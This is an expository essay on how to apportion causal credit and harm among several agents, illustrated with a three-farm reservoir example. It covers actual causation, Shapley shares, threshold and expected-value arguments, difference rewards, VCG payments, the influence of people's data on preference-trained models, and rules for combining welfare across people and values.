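2. There are some other quantities (possibly none) such that, if one holds them at the values they actually had and replaces the event with the alternative, the other outcome follows.
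3. No smaller part of the event would pass the test.

With nothing held fixed, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Holding things fixed solves the problem of preemption. In the month when C stood ready, C actually drew 10. If that draw stays at 10 and A's changes from 4 to 10, the reservoir ends at 60 and the fish die, so A's restraint caused their survival.

This doesn't help in the overdetermined month, because C actually drew 4, and if C's draw is held at 4, the fish live whatever A does. They die only if both draws change. The two draws are therefore the cause together, and each is what Beckers and colleagues call part of a cause.

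These verdicts depend on which quantities the model includes. If a model of Batman's death contains only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, then the death is overdetermined. Beckers and colleagues add two quantities, one for whether his heart stopped and one for whether the ball killed him. The ball did not kill him, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. They accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but point out that the dispute cannot begin until someone has written down the causal structure.

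For an event to count as harming a person, they require that it caused a worse outcome rather than a better one, and that the person ends up below some default level of well-being. They doubt that benefit is always the mirror image of harm, but the causal test applies to good outcomes too. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car when it steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob in the driver's seat. Without the swerve, he would have suffered much worse injuries. But if one removes the swerve while holding fixed that the car never hit the stationary one, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. They add a stricter definition of harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. Under that definition, the swerve did not harm Bob. In the example, Bob disagrees because he thinks the car could have alerted him and he would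 have steered clear.

The example shows why actual causation cannot replace the counterfactual comparison. The test for actual causation relies on an imagined state in which the car hits neither the fence nor the other vehicle, but neither of the two available actions, swerving or doing nothing, leads to that state. Similarly, A caused the fish to survive in the month when C stood ready, but the fish would have done just as well if A had drawn 10. A is therefore the one to thank for the fish's survival, even though A's choice did not lead to a better state for them.

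### Shapley shares

Actual causation identifies who took part, but it doesn't say how much of the outcome belongs to each. The Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide an effect between a clinician and an AI system, gives each agent a number. Imagine the agents making their choices one after another, and note how much each adds to the outcome when its turn comes. An agent's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. In symbols, with n agents, agent i's share is

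Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the outcome if only the members of S act.

For the fish, let v be 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and let acting mean saving 6 units. Then v is 0 if neither farm saves, and 1 if A saves, C saves or both do. A's share is

(0! · 1! / 2!) · (1 − 0) + (1! · 0! / 2!) · (1 − 1) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

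A adds the whole outcome when it goes first and nothing when it goes second. C's share is also 1/2, and the shares sum to the whole outcome. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share of several outcomes combined is the sum of its shares of each.

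The table applies the tests to four months in which the fish need 65 units. In the last row, each farm's alternative is to save 6 units.

| Month | Result | Effect of each act by itself | Actual cause | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C each save 6 | 72, fish live | 0 each | A's and C's restraint jointly | 1/2 each |
| A saves 6, C stands ready | 66, fish live | 0 for A | A's restraint | 1 for A |
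| A and C each save 3 | 66, fish live | 1 each | A's restraint, and also C's | 1/2 each |
| Nobody saves | 60, fish die | −1 for each farm | Each farm's draw | −1/3 each |

The second row divides the outcome between acts, with C's draw fixed at 10. One could also divide it between the farms' plans, which would count C's readiness to step in as a contribution. Either A's plan or C's plan alone would have saved the fish, so each farm would get 1/2. Paying C for standing ready makes sense if the regulator wants backups.

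A and C get the same shares in the first and third rows, but their situations differ. When each saves 6 units, either one could have drawn its full permit without hurting the fish, but when each saves 3, neither could. An agent that consults only its share can't tell these months apart, so shares are a poor guide to action. Kagan gives an example of the same problem, which goes back to Parfit. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each counts 5 lives as their share, each has a reason to stay even when they could leave and save someone else who would otherwise die. Leaving is better, since the other four would still save the 25. The example uses equal shares, but the Shapley value also gives each person 5 lives. Shares are more useful for splitting a fixed reward, such as a payment the operator has promised for keeping the fish alive.

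### A small chance of a large effect

An agent choosing in advance usually doesn't know whether others will do enough without it. Some consequentialists think this uncertainty rescues the one-agent comparison. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever the shop has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore

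1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the order cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it. If a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer gains by eating it, as Kagan assumes, the expected result of buying one is bad.

Kagan then corrects this first version, because whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The butcher orders two crates and would have ordered two after 66 sales, so none of the 67 customers made a difference. That includes the 50th, whose purchase triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. If the shop sells exactly 50, all 50 customers made a difference, since 49 sales would have led to only one order. The chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25 is again 1 in 25, if all remainders after dividing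 by 25 are equally likely.

A day with 67 sales is like the month when A and C both saved, and a day with 50 sales is like the month when any farm could have kept the fish alive. On most days the one-agent comparison assigns no chickens to anyone, but on 1 day in 25 it assigns 25 to every customer. Over many days this averages one chicken per purchase, which gives the right total.

Kagan accepts that the argument fails for someone with better information. If a reliable caller tells a customer that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day, the customer knows that buying one more will not affect any order.

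### Acts with no chance of making a difference

The argument works only if there is a point at which one more act changes the outcome. Julia Nefsky has argued that some collective harms and benefits may lack such a point. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses a case of Parfit's in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand thirsty men are in a desert. A cart will carry any water that people donate and divide it equally among the men. All the pints together would relieve their thirst, but one pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel. If no single pint ever changes how anyone feels, the chance of making a difference is zero, so the expected benefit of donating a pint is also zero, however large the total benefit.

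Kagan denies that acts can together cause perceptible harm if none of them makes a perceptible difference. Imagine a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount supposedly too small for the victim to notice. Asked whether they are in pain, the victim says "no" with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on. If no switch changed the answer, it would still be "no" with all of them on. So at least one switch must make a difference that the victim can perceive.

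Nefsky has objected that this dismisses the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. "In pain" may be vague in the same way, with no first switch that makes it true. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, answers that the relevant question is how painful each state is. If every state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it obviously isn't. So some switch must change the pain, even if the victim can't tell which.

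This reply seems better than Kagan's because it doesn't require the victim to notice anything. But it assumes that an unnoticeable change in pain can matter morally, which Hedden defends and others reject. Hedden also allows that a series of steps can make things worse even though no single step does, because neighbouring states may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly as good. He thinks that, under a suitable theory of choice, people should still do their part in most of these cases.

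*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) sets out in full another of Nefsky's cases, in which there is certainly no tipping point within reach. Two starving hikers need food, and a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has a quarter. Their combined $15.25 buys three bars, as would $15 without the quarter. Unlike the water that A or C saved, the quarter would not have been enough for anything by itself. It belongs to no smallest group, it is no part of an actual cause, and its Shapley share is zero. So none of these methods gives credit to a contribution just for adding to the total.

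Nefsky concludes that people have strong reason to contribute only if their act could help, but holds that an act can help without being what makes the difference. Nye and colleagues agree that the act must be able to help, but argue that the strength of the reason has to be proportional to the expected benefit, which depends on the chance of making a difference. Otherwise, they argue, the theory couldn't explain why someone should spend an evening helping to organise a union rather than arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

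### Buffers, and when the argument holds

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that thresholds exist, but argues that a single purchase can be very unlikely to cross one. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000 shirts. Given Richard's sales record, the chance that he sells exactly 18,001 is far smaller than that, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero.

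Budolfson thinks real supply chains work much the same way. Wholesalers sell surplus meat to dog food makers, and ranchers raise about as many cattle as their land and budget allow, even if the price moves by a cent. These buffers absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. A buffer's reliability matters more than its size, because an agent who knows the threshold is some way off can almost rule out being decisive.

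Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately produce more animals and waste more meat so that no single purchase can affect production. If only the effects of individual acts count, the farmers would have made buying meat harmless by causing more suffering. When an assessor judges agents one at a time, they can likewise escape blame by making sure that no single act is decisive.

Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them. The chance of reaching a threshold falls, but the effect of crossing it tends to grow, and Kagan's calculation depends only on the product of the two. The T-shirt case is different because we are told both the threshold and the sales figures. Shoppers know neither for chickens, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds for long-run production. A fall in profits may not change a rancher's herd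 this year, but it can shrink next year's budget or discourage someone from entering the business. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) adds that Budolfson's objection works only if demand is predictable, and someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons has grounds to suspect that others may be doing the same.

Hedden concedes that no argument from the armchair can settle the probability, and this seems to be the main lesson of the exchange. With a single threshold, the expected effect of one more act is

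(size of the change at the threshold) × (probability that the others stop exactly one act short of it).

This equals the average effect if the agent's uncertainty about the total is spread evenly over at least one full gap between thresholds, and if the change at each threshold matches the size of the gap. Better information can raise or lower the result. Suppose Richard's threshold were the 15,001st sale, and the number of other sales were equally likely to be anything from 14,000 to 16,000. The chance of being decisive would be 1 in 2,001, and the expected effect would be about 2.5 shirts, well above the average. At the reservoir, if A thinks that C is as likely to save 6 units as to save none, and B never saves, A's restraint has a one in two chance of saving the fish, which falls to zero once A sees that C has saved.

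For one agent's contribution to make a difference, the total also has to stop rising at a threshold. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* discusses Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushes greenhouse gas emissions over a threshold, the rest of the world would have done so a fraction of a second later anyway. The philosopher John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to be good as bad, so these effects cancel out in an expected-value calculation. A trip could still matter if global emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, but the chance of that is extremely small.

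Nefsky then poses a dilemma. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun most Sundays and wastes energy in many other ways. Ms. Green lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment. If the expected harm is too small to outweigh the enjoyment, neither drive is wrong, and nor are Lavish's many others. If the expected harm is large enough, Green's rare trip is wrong too. The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that expected value settles what each person is obliged to do. It is a weaker objection to using expected value to measure effects, since two trips with equal emissions plausibly have equal expected effects.

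### Rewards for learning agents

Engineers face the same problem when several programs learn together from a shared result. If each program receives the team's total score, it can hardly tell which part of the score its own action earned. A common remedy is the difference reward, which for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with i's action replaced by a default),

where G is the score for the whole system and a is the list of everyone's actions. The second term doesn't depend on what i did, so any change in i's action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. A program that pursues its own difference reward therefore also improves the team's score, as long as the others' actions stay the same.

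That last condition causes trouble when the outcome is overdetermined. Suppose programs run the three farms, and the default is a draw of 10. G is the total harvest, plus 20 if the fish live. B always draws 10.

| Who saves 6 units | Harvest | Fish | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Only one of them | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If both save, each receives 38 − 44 = −6. This reward encourages A to stop saving, which raises G if C goes on saving, because one saver is enough. But C receives the same reward, and if both programs respond by drawing 10, the fish die and G falls to 30, the worst result in the table. Saving alone would then earn either program 44 − 30 = 14, so both may start saving again.

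The difference reward is even worse as a measure of credit. A and C together raised G from 30 to 38, yet their difference rewards add up to −12. Each farm's Shapley value is 4, the average of the 14 it adds by saving first and the −6 it adds by saving second. The difference reward shows which way a single agent should adjust, so a designer who uses it should have agents adjust one at a time or give them some way to coordinate.

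### The pivot payment and people's data

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who may misstate what they want, has a similar formula. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, everyone reports how much each option is worth to them, and the group takes the option with the highest total. Under the usual version, each person then makes a pivot payment equal to

(the others' total under the option that is best for them) − (the others' total under the option chosen).

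The payment equals the value that everyone else loses because the person participates. The person's gain minus this payment equals the total value of the decision minus an amount that the person can't influence. Each person acting alone therefore does best by reporting honestly.

Suppose the farms are deciding whether to close a sluice to protect the fish. Compared with leaving it open, closing it is worth 3 to A, 3 to C and −4 to B. The total is 2, so they close it. Without A, the total would have been −1 and the sluice would have stayed open, so A pays 1. C pays 1 for the same reason. Now suppose that closing it is worth 5 each to A and C. Without A, the total would have been 5 − 4 = 1 and the sluice would still have been closed, so A pays nothing, and neither does C. The mechanism therefore charges no one for the loss of 4 that A and C together impose on B.

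A and C can exploit this gap by lying together. Suppose closing the sluice is worth only 1 to each of them, so the true total is −2 and the sluice should stay open. If both claim it is worth 5, the sluice closes and neither pays, because either claim would be enough to close it without the other. The guarantee of honesty covers only one person lying alone, so two people who collude can defeat it.

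Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply the idea behind the pivot payment to AI models that learn from people's judgements. Developers often ask many people which of two answers is better and train a model on the pooled choices, so one person's data can change how the model treats everyone else. To measure the effect of person n on person m, they compare two models:

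effect of n on m = (m's welfare under the model trained on everyone) − (m's welfare under the model trained without n).

A person's welfare here means how much better the model's choices suit them than a random choice between the two options would. The effect of n on the rest of the population is the weighted sum of n's effects on everyone else's welfare. The measure requires no payments. Unlike the difference reward, which holds the other agents' actions fixed, it allows the model's decisions to change when n's data are removed.

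In one experiment with 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the researchers chose the model's behaviour so that nobody's welfare would fall below a set floor. A few people needed this protection, and including them made everyone else worse off. A person's large negative effect on others is therefore no evidence of wrongdoing, since it may only reflect what others lose when that person is protected from harm. Estimates of this effect can also be noisy. When the researchers made them twice, from random halves of each person's answers, the two sets correlated at 0.90 for choices about kidney patients but only 0.46 for choices about food donations.

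This measure can also miss a person's influence when the outcome is overdetermined. Suppose three people judge one question, with values of 5, 5 and −4, as in the second sluice example. A model that maximises total welfare chooses the outcome the first two prefer, and would still choose it if either of them left. Each therefore has a measured effect of zero on the third person, although together they decide the question against that person.

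The standard training method behaves somewhat differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, it affects welfare as if the model answered each question by copying a randomly chosen person. If all three people always pick the option they prefer, the model sides with the first two two-thirds of the time. If one of them leaves, it sides with the one who remains half the time. Each one's measured effect on the third person is therefore −4 × (2/3 − 1/2), or about −0.67, and the two effects add up to about −1.33. If both left, the model would always side with the third person, so their true joint effect is −4 × (2/3 − 0), or about −2.67, which is twice as large.

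Shapley shares would add up to the joint effect, but calculating them exactly means considering a model for every possible subset of people, and 2,387 people have 2 to the power of 2,387 subsets. In practice, one would have to estimate the shares from a sample of the orders in which people can be added. Leaving out whole groups of like-minded people at once takes less computation. This applies Feit's comparison to data, but someone has to decide who counts as like-minded.

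## Combining effects on different people and values

Once an assessor knows what an action changed, the gains and losses still have to be weighed against each other. Take again the month in which B may take over part of the allowance that A leaves. Compared with an ordinary month, A's harvest falls by 6 units, B's rises by 4, and the reservoir ends 2 units higher. If a stored unit of water is worth w units of harvest, the net change is

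−6 + 4 + 2w = −2 + 2w,

so A's restraint made things better if w is above 1 and worse if it is below 1.

The right w depends on what happens to the stored water. A unit that some farm draws next month is worth about one unit of harvest, which is the break-even value of w. It is worth more if it saves a crop in a drought, and nothing if the reservoir overflows in spring. The formula also gives a unit of harvest the same weight whoever gets it. If A is the poorest farm and the regulator counts its losses one and a half times, the net change is −9 + 4 + 2w, which is positive only if w exceeds 2.5.

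### Pareto improvements and compensation

Some economists have looked for tests that avoid such weights. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, describes a Pareto improvement as a reform that leaves everyone at least as well off and some people better off. If we measure the farms' welfare by their harvests, A's restraint fails this test because A has 6 units less. (If A cares so much about the reservoir that it prefers the new state, nobody is worse off by their own standards and the restraint may pass.) Going back to an ordinary month would also fail, because B would lose 4 units. The test doesn't rank the two states, as is the case whenever a change has both winners and losers.

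The Kaldor–Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, ranks many more states. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. On harvest alone, A's restraint fails because B's gain of 4 cannot cover A's loss of 6. But if the people who benefit from the stored water would give up more than 2 units of harvest for it, they and B could cover A's loss together. They would do so when w is above 1, so the test agrees with the sum above, provided that w reflects what people would give up for the water.

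An obvious objection is that A may never be compensated. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* gives the hypothetical example of a dam that supplies power to nearby towns but floods the valley's fields, leaving the farmers with only their hillside sheep pastures. The dam passes the test if the townspeople could more than compensate the farmers, pay for the dam and still come out ahead. Some critics object that such a change may be bad even if the farmers are compensated, since it can make rich winners richer and leave the losers about as poor as before.

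How much people would pay also depends on how much they have. Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people and firms, in part because the result depends on who owned what at the start. A rich farm might offer a lot for a little extra water, while a poor village that needs it far more could offer almost nothing. A value of w derived from such offers would partly measure income.

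A change and its reversal can both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* discusses an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which two people each prefer one unit of each of two goods to two units of either. Suppose B and C have these preferences for sacks of seed and tanks of water. B has two sacks and C has one tank. A project would leave B with one sack and C with two tanks. If C then gave B a tank, B would have one of each, which it prefers to two sacks, and C would have one tank, as before. The project passes. Once it is complete, undoing it also passes, because B would again have two sacks and could give one to C. C would then have one of each, which it prefers to two tanks, and B would have one sack, as it did under the project.

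Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which approves a change only if the change passes and its reversal fails. According to *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, analysts pay attention to the paradox in theory but seldom in practice. The paradox arises in the example because the number of sacks a tank is worth depends on how many tanks and sacks a farm already has. If w is fixed, it cannot arise, because reversing the change only reverses the sign of −2 + 2w.

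### People first or values first

With several people and several values, the order of combining can change the verdict. Suppose a new rule about cameras at the reservoir affects two agents, who score the change for security and for privacy:

| | Security | Privacy | Agent's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second agent | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Mean for the value | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

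If we take each agent's minimum and then the mean of the two agents, the result is −0.4, so the change counts as bad. If we take the mean for each value and then the minimum of the two values, the result is +0.2, so it counts as good. The first method makes sense if better security does not make up for a loss of privacy to the same person. The second makes sense if the aim is that neither value should suffer overall.

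Sierra and colleagues name four functions for combining scores in either order. To combine values first, p combines each agent's scores across values, and f combines the results across agents. To combine agents first, q combines the agents' scores for each value, and g combines the results across values. They note that plain averages give the same result in either order (+0.2 here), but that the order matters in general because agents may combine their values in different ways.

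The order of averaging can make a large difference to the result. Suppose an action scores +0.8 on security and −0.4 on privacy for the first agent, and the reverse for the second. If the first agent cares only about security and the second only about privacy, each has an overall score of +0.8, and so does the pair. If each instead cares only about the value on which they lose, the pair's score is −0.4. Averaging across the agents for each value first discards the information about who cares about what. It gives +0.2 for both values in both cases, so any weighted average of the two is also +0.2.

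Economists who measure poverty face the same choice when they have data on several aspects of people's lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* compares two distributions of two attributes, which could be income and health. In one, Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (2, 2). In the other, Ann has (1, 2) and Bob has (2, 1). Each attribute has the same distribution in both cases, one person with 1 and one with 2, so a method that starts with the attributes cannot tell them apart. A method that starts with the people can, though its verdict depends on how it combines the numbers:

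| Within a person | Across people | Ann (1, 1), Bob (2, 2) | Ann (1, 2), Bob (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the attributes | Add the people | 6 | 6 |
| Add the attributes | Take the worst-off | 2 | 3 |
| Take the lower attribute | Add the people | 3 | 2 |
| Take the lower attribute | Take the worst-off | 1 | 1 |

Starting with people therefore seems better when the aim is to find who has several disadvantages at once. It is less natural for a value such as equality, which describes the whole distribution rather than any one farm's share. One can ask each farmer how much they mind the inequality, or score equality once for the group and add that score at the end.

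### Arrow's theorem

If the farms give only rankings, the assessor has less to work with. Suppose they have to decide whether to store some spare water, share it out or sell it to a town:

- A ranks the plans store, share, sell.
- B ranks them share, sell, store.
- C ranks them sell, store, share.

The farms prefer storing to sharing, sharing to selling, and selling to storing, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore doesn't identify a best plan.

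Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a flaw in majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that he wanted a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking of the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
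4. There is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
5. The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y.

With three or more alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

An assessor who compares only two states, such as the months with and without A's restraint, can avoid this problem, because majority voting meets all the conditions when there are two alternatives. The theorem matters when there are three or more states to compare, for example if A could have drawn 4, 7 or 10 units and the farms want to know which would have been best. The same mathematical problem arises if an assessor ranks the states separately by harvest, equality and water level, without measuring how much better one state is than another, and then combines the three rankings. The first condition may be easier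 to give up in that case, because some combinations of rankings may be physically impossible.

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can get around his theorem by using either utilities that can be compared between people or grades. The scores of Sierra and colleagues contain this kind of extra information, so averaging them does not conflict with Arrow's result, but it does require 0.5 from A to mean the same as 0.5 from B.

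Putting everyone's scores on the same range is not enough to ensure this. Suppose one plan gives farm A 10 units and farm B 6, and another gives A 8 and B 10. If each farm scores its best plan 1 and its worst 0, the plans tie with one point each. Now add a third plan that gives A nothing and B 8. A's scores for the original plans become 1 and 0.8, while B's are still 0 and 1, so the second plan beats the first by 1.8 to 1. Adding a plan that nobody chose has changed the ranking of the original two, which violates Arrow's fifth condition.

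### Harsanyi's theorem and comparing welfare

John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences between risky prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

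W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

give or take a constant. If the group must also prefer a prospect that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

This supports adding up gains and losses, but it does not determine how to weight them. We can multiply a person's utilities by any positive number and the utilities will still describe the same choices, so we cannot learn from A's and B's choices alone how A's loss compares with B's gain. Amartya Sen and others have objected that a utility function that represents someone's choices under risk need not measure how well their life goes.

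Utility also doesn't have to rise in proportion to harvest. Suppose the farms have equal weights and each farm's utility is the logarithm of its harvest, so that losing 6 units out of 10 hurts much more than gaining 4 helps. The harvests this month are 4, 14 and 10. Three equal harvests of about 8.24, the cube root of their product, would have the same total utility. Economists call this equal harvest the equally-distributed equivalent, and they use the drop in the total, here from 28 units to 24.7, to measure the harm that inequality does. Compared with the ordinary month's 30 units, A's restraint now lowers the evenly shared harvest by about 5.3 units instead of 2, so w has to exceed about 2.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that in a case like this the measure reflects how people's utility depends on income, not a principled objection to inequality.

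Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's conditions give no weight to whether each person gets a fair chance. Suppose one extra permit can go to farm A or farm B, and it adds 1 to the utility of whichever farm gets it. Giving it to A and tossing a coin for it both have a total expected utility of 1, so if the two farms' utilities have equal weight, the group has to be indifferent between these options. Yet the coin toss seems fairer. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that if the farmers care about fair treatment, their utilities should already include it.

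The coin toss also shows that it matters when we average over chance. The minimum of the farms' expected gains is 0.5, but if we take the minimum in each outcome and then average, we get 0, because one farm always gets nothing. Montes and Sierra note that order matters in the same way when combining values, because the minimum of expected values is not generally the same as the expected value of the minimum.

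Comparisons of welfare between people therefore rest partly on value judgements, but that is no reason to avoid them. Lionel Robbins's work in the 1930s encouraged economists to avoid such comparisons, but he explained in 1981 that he had meant only to make clear that they involve value judgements. A regulator who declines to choose weights for the farms will probably end up weighting each unit of harvest equally, which is also a value judgement.

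### When neither state is better

Some philosophers would say there is no right w to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The main argument that such cases exist relies on slightly improving one option. Joseph Raz imagines a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

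The same could be true of the reservoir. Suppose the regulator thinks that neither the ordinary month nor the month of A's restraint is better. If they were equally good, an extra tenth of a unit of water would make the month of restraint better than the ordinary one. If the regulator doubts that it would, the two months were not equally good.

Philosophers have resisted the argument in several ways. One state may be better although we don't know enough to tell which. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is indeterminate which state is better. Derek Parfit held that some things are only imprecisely equal, so a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, called being on a par. She takes Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other, and imagines a series of sculptors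 starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small step could not turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

An assessor can allow for these views by using a range for w and calling a state better only if it is better for every w in the range. If any w from 0.8 to 1.5 is reasonable, the net change from A's restraint lies between −0.4 and +1, so neither month is better. With an extra tenth of a unit of water, the net change lies between −0.32 and +1.15, so still neither month is better, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. The regulator's response should depend on why the range exists. If the cause is ignorance, better drought forecasts may narrow the range. If the cause is vagueness, the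 regulator may have to choose a figure.

Treating every unranked change as acceptable can do harm over time. Suppose the farms trade the 2 extra units of water for 1.7 units of harvest next month. The net change is 1.7 − 2w, which lies between −1.3 and +0.1, so this swap is unranked too. But after both months the reservoir is back where it was and the farms have lost 0.3 units of harvest, so the overall result is worse for any w. An assessor who uses a range should therefore also compare the first state with the last.

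### Averages, minimums and products

Most designers of regulated systems need some rule for combining effects, even if its justification is incomplete. Montes and Sierra simulate a society with two goals, equality and fairness, by which they mean punishing tax evaders. They multiply the scores for the two goals. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative so that two failures do not count as a success. They call this rule demanding because the result is high only if both scores are high.

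The table applies their rule, the mean and the minimum to the equality and water scores from the reservoir:

| Month | Equality | Water | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A saves and B responds | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| A saves and B draws 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

A's restraint makes things worse by the mean and better by the minimum, whether or not B responds. It makes things worse by the product if B responds, and slightly better if B does not.

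Multiplying the scores has a serious flaw when one of them is negative. If fairness stays at −0.9 while equality rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the product falls from −0.09 to −0.81. This breaks the Pareto principle as applied to values, which requires that improving one value without harming another never makes the overall result worse. Multiplication is safer if the designer first rules out states with a negative score.

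Montes and Sierra also measure whether a set of rules serves several values at once. The values are compatible to degree d if the average score of the final states under those rules is at least d for every value. The researchers searched for the best tax rules for each purpose, with these results:

| Tax rules chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
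| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| The product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Pursuing equality alone did badly on fairness because it let most evaders become the richest people in the society. Pursuing fairness alone still produced a moderate amount of equality, although it made many law-abiding agents poorer. The last two rows show that maximising compatibility, which depends only on the minimum, raised equality by 0.03 compared with the product rule but lowered fairness by 0.14. Someone who cares roughly equally about both values would probably prefer the rules in the third row.

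### Keeping the assessments apart

Noriega and colleagues leave the choice of how to combine values to the people who design a system together, who always include its owner, builders and users. These people agree on shared goals and on how to measure and combine them, but each also keeps their own values and way of assessing the result. A full assessment covers how effectively the system's rules achieve the shared goals, whether their side effects and costs are reasonable, and how acceptable the rules are to each party by that party's own standards.

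For the reservoir, the shared goal might be to end the month with at least 50 units, which the farms achieve with or without A's restraint. A would report a loss of 6 units of harvest and B a gain of 4. Reporting these separately shows the regulator who might have grounds for complaint, which a net figure of −2 + 2w does not. But a single figure for acceptability in this scheme combines all the stakeholders' assessments, so anyone who wants one still faces the problem of combining people's judgements. The scheme also assumes that the parties can reach consensus on the shared goals. If they cannot, they need another procedure for choosing the goals, and Arrow's theorem limits what properties that procedure can have.

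### Learning how groups weigh values

Recent research tries to find out how people in a society weigh their values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a society by a few groups, each with its own weights for the same values. Their 2025 study looked at how Swiss train travellers weighed time, cost and comfort when each chose several times between two routes. The method alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members. It aims for groups that represent their members well but differ clearly from each other.

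With a single group, the learned weights predicted 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. Nearly all the weight was on comfort. The researchers suggest a possible reason, which is that they had left the meaning of comfort open in the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the model could fit comfort to the choices people made. With three groups the figure rose to 84.5%:

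| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Main weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense given facts the method did not use. About 23% of the travellers in the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% overall, and shopping trips were about twice as common as average in the cost group. The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence that the groups are real, because the method can assign each traveller to the best group, and more groups give it more options.

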